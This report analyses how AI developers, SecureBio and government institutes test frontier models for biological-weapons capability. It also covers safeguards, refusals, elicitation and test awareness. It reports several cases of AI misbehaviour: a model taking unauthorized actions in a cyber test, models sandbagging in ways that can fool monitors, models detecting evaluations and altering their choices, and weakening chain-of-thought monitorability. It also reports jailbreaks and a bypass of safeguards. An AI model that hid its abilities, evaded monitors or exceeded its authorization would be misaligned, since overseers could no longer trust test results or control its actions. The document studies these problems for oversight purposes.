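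Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) was harsher in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, arguing that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why those results showed that their models were safe. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. He called Anthropic's thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd".

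Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. In one of his examples, about AI research rather than biology, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts. He acknowledged picking his examples selectively, because the companies published too little for a systematic analysis.

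A reader replied that high thresholds were defensible because test questions leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as remembering and learning over a long period. That may be true, but the same reader could not see why Anthropic would then treat Opus 4 as potentially dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe. The results in Anthropic's model report fit Stein-Perlman's criticism of the Sonnet 4 decision well. They count much less against the Opus 4 decision, which required only that the evidence be inconclusive.

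A company that uses secret results to support a law owes more openness than one that only changes its own product, because laws bind competitors, researchers and users who have not seen the evidence. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described the planning trial as showing "clearer warning signs" than earlier research. It concluded that policymakers had to pay attention to the subject, but it did not use the trial to call for a particular law.

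The company could meet this obligation without publishing the rubric. It could show the rubric, the plans and the scores to specialists chosen by a legislature or regulator, and let them publish their conclusions without needing its approval. American intelligence agencies had a similar option with Curveball.

### How much of the missing detail is hazardous?

Readers can use the STREAM standard to examine the infohazard argument item by item. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover a test's relevance to a real threat, its construction and grading, how testers got answers from the model, the model's scores, the comparison with humans and the interpretation of the results. Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body has vouched for those details.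 These include how to acquire weapons, how to complete critical steps of an attack and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

Reed and colleagues applied 23 of the criteria to the model reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their scores to the companies for comment before finishing. At least one of the three reports fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Anthropic did best on LAB-Bench, the public test, where it fully or partly met 11.

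The gap between 11 and 16 suggests that hazards do not explain all the omissions. For example, Google DeepMind labelled the confidence intervals for its scores on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and Anthropic did not. If one company can safely publish a kind of detail, another needs a specific reason to omit it. Such a reason may sometimes exist, because a detail that is harmless for a general biology test could be dangerous for a weapons test.

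The seven criteria that none of the reports met are harder to judge. The lack of example questions is hard to excuse, since OpenAI had published a redacted one in its 2024 study. But a full account of how the testers got answers from the model could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so readers may have to settle for a statement from an independent body.

STREAM does not cover human trials, so Reed and colleagues did not score the planning trial. McCaslin and colleagues commented only that such trials lose much of their value if outsiders cannot examine the method. Their description of sensitive information can still help identify which of the missing details are sensitive. It would probably cover the full rubric, the plans and the detailed errors, but not the meaning of the ± figures, the maximum score, the participants' education, the number of graders, how often they agreed,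 or whether Anthropic set the thresholds before seeing the results.

In explaining the 2.8 threshold, Anthropic said that its best estimates of real-world uplift came from a probabilistic model, which it did not publish. The full model might describe how an attack would work, but the company could probably still have published its general structure and said how much the threshold would change if the main assumptions were wrong.

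Anthropic (2025) later removed some text from the public version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human work, but included a review of the report by METR, an outside evaluation group. Readers could have learned from a similar review of the planning trial whether the rubric was sensible and whether the thresholds had a good basis. The biology section of the Claude 4 model report includes no such review.

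### What Anthropic said in 2026

Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had not settled whether the model crossed the novice threshold. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded, with high uncertainty, that the models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold. The company was uncertain because it did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of hands-on skill, and its tests used substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Taking the safeguards into account, it rated the overall risk from these models as very low but not negligible.

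By then, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored above the human level on all four parts of LAB-Bench and 0.912 on one of the virology tasks. Anthropic had not repeated the planning trial with it and listed the Opus 4 result instead. The company explained that it reserved these expensive trials for weaker models that might need only ASL-2 protections. This is a sensible use of money if the strongest models will get ASL-3 protections anyway, but it leaves the models most likely to be dangerous without human trials, so Anthropic's uncertainty about them is unlikely to shrink.

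Laboratory evidence did not resolve the question either. In 2024, Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The much larger Active Site trial found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

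In its February 2026 report, Anthropic also judged that even Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, though it called this risk "low" with substantial uncertainty. This judgment is compatible with the earlier warning about Opus 4, because the ASL-3 decision concerned novices. Novices know little, so a model's general knowledge could greatly improve their plans while adding almost nothing to what an expert already knows.

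Anthropic had said much the same about experts in 2025. One biosecurity expert questioned the Claude 4 models for two days and found that Opus 4 could help in at least one place but was not meaningfully better than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's models were clearly below the level of concern in four of six tests on computer-based tasks related to analyzing and designing pathogens.

A trained biologist working alone who wants to make a known pathogen does not fit neatly into either category, because they know far more than a novice but lack the resources of a state program. The planning trial tested people whom Anthropic called novices, and the tests for the higher threshold concentrated on new weapons, so neither directly measured how much a 2025 model would have helped such a biologist.

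## The Virology Capabilities Test: who holds the questions and why scores change

Anthropic ran its planning trial only on its own models, so the results cannot show whether a competitor's model was more or less dangerous. Ho and Berg found that in 2025 companies rarely ran one another's tests, apart from the public question sets. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) avoids this problem because no AI developer owns it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, published it with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025, and several competing developers have since reported scores on it.

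### How SecureBio wrote and checked the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, 68 of whom contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and dropped any that they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test omits general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

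For the human comparison, virologists answered only questions in areas they had named as their specialties. They could use the internet, and they scored an average of 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. When SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had been given, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

The specialists' average of 22.1% in their own fields looks very low partly because of the scoring. In the usual format, a question lists four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question has seven statements and someone judges each correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of getting credit is *p*⁷. Someone who is right about 81% of the statements therefore gets credit for about 23% of the questions, while someone who is right about 89%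 gets credit for about 44%. So o3 could have scored twice as high as the experts with a fairly modest advantage on each statement.

Another explanation, from SecureBio, is that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and a model trained on a whole field's writing may predict that agreement better than any one specialist does. SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and the key may not have been right each time.

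Ho and Berg thought the VCT much more informative about biological risk than the other common question sets, because it tests practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. However, it tests only how well a model answers questions. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, pointed out that the test covers only single exchanges, whereas someone in a laboratory would ask a long series of questions when experiments went wrong. The Active Site trial, which used leading models from the same period, found no significant improvement in novices' laboratory results.

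The test also came out 14 months after the first model to beat the median virologist, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was released in February 2024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the delay as a reason for testing models more rigorously before release.

### Who can get the questions

SecureBio does not post the full question set online, so access depends on SecureBio rather than on the developer whose model is being tested. Many people outside SecureBio have still used the test. Anthropic's model report for Claude Opus 4.5, quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, one researcher ran the test's text-only questions on models from all the major AI companies. SecureBio is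 also helping to build the test into the European Commission's framework for assessing models.

One reason to restrict the questions is that they could help an attacker. This concern is weaker for the VCT than for some other tests, because SecureBio left out the most hazardous material and the remaining methods are ones researchers use every day. It is stronger for SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse.

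The other reason scores change is that later models may train on the questions, which can happen with any test. To prevent this, SecureBio forbids developers to train on its questions, and it does not give them the answers to the private tests it runs on their behalf. It also puts distinctive pieces of text, called canary strings, in its files so that leaked copies are easy to find. It keeps some questions, called a holdout set, entirely to itself. If a model did much better on the shared questions than on equally hard holdout questions, SecureBio would suspect that the model had seen the shared ones before.

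### Who should own a test of dangerous abilities?

A developer that owns its test can run it as often as it likes during training and can include very hazardous material, because the questions never leave the company. But it can also choose a test that is unlikely to produce a worrying result, tune the model until the result is acceptable, or drop the test after a bad result. Outsiders may not find out, especially if the company withholds as much detail as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.

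SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* warns that a company could suppress a model's performance on a test of dangerous abilities while those abilities continued to grow. A holdout set would reveal this if the company suppressed performance only on the questions it had seen, but not if it made the model perform badly on the whole subject whenever it was tested.

OpenAI has tried a compromise with GeneBench-Pro, a test of research skill in computational biology. According to *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, OpenAI published 10 of the 129 problems, gave another 50 to the testing firm Artificial Analysis and kept the rest. Artificial Analysis can check OpenAI's scores on those 50, but OpenAI decided what the test would cover.

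If an outsider owns the test, a developer cannot rewrite it, and the outsider can put the same questions to competing companies' models. The outsider still needs access to those models. SecureBio had pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and needed OpenAI to switch off its biological content filters. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio complains that developers often decide what outsiders may test, and that nothing obliges developers to act on the results.

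The outsider also needs money. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio has licensed tests to several developers, received grants from the developers' industry forum, and won contracts with the American government and the European Union. It has also supplied datasets that developers used to make their models safer, so it sometimes tests products that it helped to improve. SecureBio says that it discloses its funding, never accepts money that depends on a result, and does not let developers remove unfavorable findings from its reports. These rules limit a developer's influence over a report, but the developer can still stop inviting SecureBio to test its models. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund, which would make testers less dependent on any single company.

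Public tests are the easiest kind to check because anyone can repeat them and look for mistakes. But developers can train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, and can choose to report only the public tests that suit them. Test writers also have to leave out anything hazardous, which tends to make the questions less relevant. In one part of LAB-Bench, for example, models have to find errors that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg object that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

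A test like the VCT is the best of these options for comparing companies, mainly because its weaknesses are easier to see. Readers can find out who paid SecureBio and how long it had access to a model, but not which internal tests a developer ran and never mentioned.

### The elicitation gap

Even when testers hold good questions, a model's score also depends on how they get answers out of it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they get and the highest score the model could get. Nobody can measure it exactly, because nobody knows what the best possible effort would achieve. Testers can only change one part of the setup at a time and see whether the score rises.

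Some of the gap comes from trivial problems. When Reflection, an American developer, tested 13 downloadable models for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it prompted them to write "ANSWER" followed by a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing. Reflection removed the sign before scoring so that their correct answers got credit. It also capped response length, and a model that reached the limit before answering got no credit.

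Scores also depend on computing effort, because many current models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* says the company tests dangerous capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper limit of what a model can do, but runs its safety tests at the lowest setting available to users, because that is closer to how most people use the model. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but a reader who compared a high-effort score with a low-effort one could mistake the difference in settings for a difference between models.

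Tools can matter even more, especially for longer tasks. Testers usually connect a model to a harness, software that lets it search the web, run code and work through several steps. They may also give it background documents, better instructions or extra training in biology. The Role of Evals lists all of these as ways a determined user could get more from a model than a standard test does.

Multiple attempts can raise a score without any change to the model. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly on each independent attempt. Its average score is 50%, however many times the testers repeat the test. But if they give credit whenever at least one of three attempts is correct, it scores

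1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

SecureBio and Reflection both report averages. More runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise it. The 87.5% figure is more relevant to a user who can recognize the right answer. The average is probably the better guide for a novice who cannot.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. According to *Five Things*, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

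A model that recognizes the test and holds back would also score too low. For all these reasons, testers often describe a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. But if the answers have leaked into the training data, the score may be higher than the model's real ability.

### What to do about refusals

Refusals are the largest complication for biology tests. A developer can train the model itself to decline certain requests, and can also put a separate filter in front of the model that blocks a request before the model starts to reason. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and harnesses on legitimate biology research tasks and found refusal rates from 7% to 74%. The developers' filters caused most of the refusals.

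Take a model that refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. If the testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score is

42 ÷ 100 = 42%.

If they leave the refused questions out, it is

42 ÷ 70 = 60%.

Both figures depend on an assumption about the 30 questions the model refused. The 42% figure counts them all as wrong. The 60% figure assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but they are not a random sample. They are probably the ones that sound most dangerous, and they could be harder or easier than average. Without refusals, the model would score between 42%, if it could answer none of them, and 72%, if it could answer all of them. That range is as wide as the refusal rate, and the test can't show where in it the model's capability lies.

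When SecureBio left out refused questions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. But GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test, and Opus 4 more than 90%. We can infer almost nothing about the rest from the few questions Opus 4 answered, so its apparent lead over GPT-5.5 should carry very little weight.

Even deciding what counts as a refusal can be difficult. On some longer tasks, GPT-5.5 first declined and then gave part or all of the answer. On several tasks, its accuracy was higher than the share of attempts without a refusal. Excluding every attempt that contained a refusal would therefore have hidden some of what the model could do.

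The best remedy is to test a version without safeguards, though these versions differ in which safeguards are removed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the filters, but the model was still trained to refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also supplied a version without that training. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* compares this version with the planned launch version on a task related to screening DNA orders. The launch version refused the task, while the version without safeguards got the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

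The launch version's result is a better guide to what an ordinary user can get, although a user who got around the safeguards might get much more. Policymakers who want to know what would happen if someone stole the weights need the other result.

### Why a newer model can score lower

SecureBio combines the results of several tests into a single score, the Bio Capabilities Index, and publishes it on a dashboard covering nine companies and more than three years of models. Some newer models score lower on the index than older models from the same family. SecureBio attributes this to safeguards that make the newer models refuse risky biology tasks, since refusals can count against a model's score.

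Suppose an older model answered all 100 questions in the worked example and got 50 right. The newer model, with 30 refusals and 42 correct answers, would score eight points lower, even though it might be able to answer as many as 72 correctly. Someone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the newer model was less capable, when it may be more capable and have stronger safeguards.

The long-term trend is upward even with refusals counted as failures. But comparing two models requires their refusal rates as well as their scores. A regulator that used the index alone could relax its requirements for a model that scored low because its safeguards made it refuse, and those safeguards might later fail.

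### Scores in 2026 and the problem of saturation

VCT scores have continued to rise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48% in November 2025. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused no questions and scored 52.0%, higher than every virologist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored them all. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% that summer.

SecureBio released a revised version of the test, with 279 questions, in July 2026. Reflection used the 107 that have no images. The best of the 13 models it tested, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for human experts on the text-only questions. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Refusals counted as wrong answers, but this probably made little difference to Beam's score. On another SecureBio test, where Reflection did measure refusals, Beam refused only 4.9% of the time, the second-highest rate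 of the 13 models.

The two models' scores come from different sets of questions, so they do not show that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, has overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol. The images may make the full test harder for models, or the revision may have removed questions that many models got wrong.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" by the end of 2025. The VCT is not yet saturated if its ceiling is 100%, but the real ceiling may be lower, because a model that gives a better answer than the answer key still loses the point.

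When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, it set its threshold for concern on the VCT at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Leading models now score more than twice that, so a threshold at this level no longer helps a company decide which of them need stronger safeguards. Companies could set the threshold above what real virologists score, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) points out that a model as knowledgeable as a virologist would then count as safe, although some virologists have the skills to do serious harm.

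SecureBio has also written a harder test, World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. The Role of Evals estimates that a new benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and that most will last only a few generations of models. Researchers can keep a continuous record of progress by running the same models on the old and new tests for a while. They can also still use a saturated test to identify a weak model.

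Harder questions will not show whether a higher score makes anyone more dangerous. The Role of Evals suggests using laboratory trials to find out. Researchers could record where a model's bad advice caused participants to fail, turn those failures into test questions, and see whether newer models answer them correctly. Nobody has yet shown that scores on such questions predict success in later trials, but if they did, testers would have a cheap substitute for a trial that costs millions of dollars.

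### Making results comparable

Organizations in different countries are developing their own biology tests, and their conclusions can appear to conflict. In August 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, set out plans for a working group of testers from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. SecureBio provides technical advice.

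NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* treats a score as a measure of a whole system tested under a particular procedure, not of the model alone. The system includes the model, its instructions, reasoning effort, tools and safeguards. The procedure includes the questions, the testers' access, the resources they used to draw out the model's abilities, the scoring rule and the human comparison. The group plans to work out which of these must be the same for a fair comparison and which can differ if testers report them. It also plans to create a standard reporting template.

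Such a template would help explain a discrepancy in SecureBio's own results. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World-Class Biology, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for the older model. In April, it had reported 53.2% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI may have improved the model before release, or the settings or harness may have changed. Listing every setting beside each score would let readers tell which.

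SecureBio runs the models on its dashboard in identical configurations to make the comparison fair, but one model may perform best with a harness that suits another badly. Reflection instead used the settings each developer recommended, which may bring out more of each model's ability but leaves more differences between the tests. Testers with the resources should report two scores for each model, one with common settings and one with the best settings they could find. The difference would give readers a rough idea of how large the elicitation gap might be.

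NTI acknowledges that better reporting cannot show whether two tests measure the same ability. The group's rules will make this harder to find out, because members may discuss only public information and may not exchange private questions, exact prompts or unpublished results. These restrictions are sensible for a group that deals with biological weapons and includes organizations from rival countries, but they prevent members from examining the private tests that most need comparison.

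The group may still design studies for organizations to carry out separately. Several organizations could agree on the settings, run their private tests on the same downloadable model, and publish only the scores and refusal rates. If they repeated this with a few models and the tests ranked the models in very different orders, readers would know that a reassuring result on one test was weak evidence of how a model would do on the others.

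## Government testing before release in Britain and the United States

Government testers can hold security clearances and read intelligence about real attackers, which a private group would struggle to do. They can also ask a model questions too hazardous for SecureBio to share with several companies. Pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or another outsider tests a model before its public release, could therefore check claims whose evidence nobody can safely publish. Britain and the United States each have an institute that does this testing, but both rely on developers to provide the models.

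### The institutes and their agreements

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in early 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

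OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Testing is voluntary in both countries, and AISI said in October 2026 that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. The developer therefore ultimately decides which models the testers get, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off.

A willing developer can give government testers extensive access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). It said the researchers tried to get past early safeguards, and that it changed its defenses in response to what they found.

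A year later, Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that the general version, Fable 5.1, blocks. Only selected American organizations could use Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way and the institute had still tested it, so Ticong could not say why Mythos 5.1 was different. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cyber test, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. These events may or may not have influenced the decision. The institute did get access to the next model, Mythos 5.2, before release.

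The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also been less stable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published accounts of both tests that November and December. For biology, the American institute used public questions about practical research tasks. Human experts did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on most of them, but the model was better at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. Giving it specialist software improved its results. On most of the question sets, o1 performed about as well as the best of the other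 models.

These results are far out of date, but the joint accounts were better reporting than most of what followed. They named the model and compared it with others, and anyone could test the released version on the public questions. The institutes also warned that they had worked with limited time and resources.

### What the British institute had found by the end of 2025

In December 2025 the British institute, AISI, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one for biology and one for chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. The best models scored up to 60% higher, which implies a score of about 61%. Models first outscored the experts at the start of 2024.

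Models did even better at explaining what had gone wrong in an experiment. Experts scored 44% on those questions, and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that included the kind of photographs a struggling beginner might send.

The models were much weaker at a longer task, designing plasmids on a computer. Plasmids are rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, and designing one means finding the right pieces of sequence and joining them correctly. The models could find the pieces in online databases, even from vague instructions, but they struggled to complete a design and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order. A set of separate questions, like the VCT, would not reveal this weakness.

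The institute also ran studies with people, including one in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same ratio would imply about 54% of the AI group, and if 5% had, about 20%.

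"Feasible" meant a score of at least five out of ten on a rubric. The institute also checked selected AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, which is stronger evidence than a score alone. But the comparison between the two groups still measured only written work, and the Active Site trial showed that help with the written part of a task can do little for the rest.

On laboratory work itself, AISI said only that novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without results from a comparison group, readers cannot tell how much the model helped. Persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more tasks, and the Active Site trial found no link between heavier model use and success at growing cells.

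The trends report is a good check on the general claim that models have become much better at biology, since no developer wrote the questions or chose the results. It is a poor check on any one company's claim, because the institute combined its results and did not set out to compare particular models or developers. For example, a reader who doubts Anthropic's decision about Claude Sonnet 4 cannot look up Sonnet 4's score. The institute withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It also said it may generally underestimate what models can do.

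It was more specific about safeguards, which matter more once a developer accepts that a model has dangerous knowledge. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they had tested. Finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This is real progress, but a skilled and patient person could still get through.

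### What the 2026 model reports disclose

By 2026 the most important biorisk claims were about experts rather than novices. In the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. It judged that the model did not reach CB-2, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

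Outside evidence would be especially useful for checking that claim. The same summary cites METR's tests to support its conclusion about automated AI research, but its passage on chemical and biological risks gives only Anthropic's own judgment.

The summary for Claude Opus 5 also lists the British institute as a tester of cyber abilities but lists no outside tester for biology. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5 and therefore needed no stronger protections than an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Relying on this comparison is a reasonable way to save effort, but a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

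OpenAI's models have had more public outside testing in biology, because SecureBio published its own results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including scores and refusal rates. The British institute's published findings of December 2026 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon cover how easily people can monitor the model, not how much biology it knows.

When a developer summarizes an outsider's findings, it chooses which to mention and how to describe them, so it can mislead without lying. "Testers found no critical risk" could describe a month of testing a version with its safeguards off or two days of testing the public version. The independent statements that STREAM suggests would address much of this problem if they listed the version tested, how long testers had and which safeguards were off.

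### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing outside testers' access, based on both what the testers can do with the model and how much the developer tells them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
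| AL2, "grey-box" | See some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all internal activity and train the model further | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the results |

Testers can use a version without safeguards at any of the three levels. For biology, having this version matters more than the level, because refusals can hide much of what a model can do. Further training is particularly useful when testers suspect that a model's answers understate its abilities. They can train it on a few correct answers and see whether its performance on other questions jumps. A jump would suggest that the model already had the ability, since a small amount of training is unlikely to teach a whole field.

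Charnock and colleagues warn that giving testers deep access to a developer's model could expose trade secrets or weaknesses in the safeguards, and that a malicious tester could misuse a model that never refuses. They suggest precautions used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of everything a tester opens. These precautions should be easier for a government institute, which already handles secrets, than for a small nonprofit.

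The shortage of time is harder to fix. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, enough to run thousands of questions but not a laboratory trial like Active Site's, however deep their access. To learn how much a new model helps people with practical work, a government would have to run the trial on an earlier model and estimate the difference, or ask the developer to delay the release. Short deadlines therefore push testers toward the narrowest kind of biorisk claim, that a model answers questions well.

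### What test awareness means for biology tests

Even a long test with deep access can mislead if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings that Britain's AISI announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

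The 96% figure is less worrying for biology tests than for alignment evaluations. An alignment evaluation measures what a model chooses to do, such as whether it will break a rule when it thinks nobody is watching, so awareness of the test can directly distort the result. A biology test usually measures what a model is able to do, and awareness lowers the score only if the model also deliberately holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. The figure also includes runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test but was not necessarily convinced.

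Suppose a model answers 60% of biology questions correctly when it tries and 10% when it holds back. If it recognizes every test but always tries, it scores 60%. If it holds back on one question in ten, it scores 55%. If it holds back every time it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, it scores

0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 60% = 12%.

The 96% figure is compatible with all three scores. Testers would notice the 12% score, because older models would have done far better. They could easily miss the 55% score, and a five-point loss would matter most for a model close to a threshold.

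In its 2025 trends report, AISI said that models could deliberately underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but that it had not detected any model doing so on its own during testing. The institute could have missed cases, because its detection methods worked less well when larger models were given more complex tasks, partly because honest and deliberate mistakes can look the same.

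One obvious check is to compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not. A rate of 96% makes that difficult. In 500 runs, only 20 would be left for comparison, and if about half of those succeeded, the standard error of their success rate would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11.

The 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 22 percentage points. The 20 runs would probably also be unusual in some way, since they did not make the model suspicious.

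Testers also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which can reveal a decision to hold back. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Testers have less to check when models need to write less and can tell who is reading. For example, 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

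Developers could help by reporting how awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior, as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic examined internal activity in its automated audits of Mythos 5.2 and concluded that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of which way the behavior changed, or by how much. The 43% is more worrying than the 96% because it concerns choices rather than thoughts, but those audits did not measure biological ability either. For a biology test, the useful experiment would be to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its score changes. That requires white-box access, or a developer willing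 to run the experiment and publish the result.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could stop a release without a testing law. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

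The concern was cybersecurity, not biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says it repeated the work with older and weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

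If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they did not already have and added almost no risk. But the account comes from the company whose product the government had stopped, and the government did not publicly explain its case. A U.S. official confirmed that the directive existed, while Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The public therefore could not tell whether officials had overreacted to the Amazon report or had other information.

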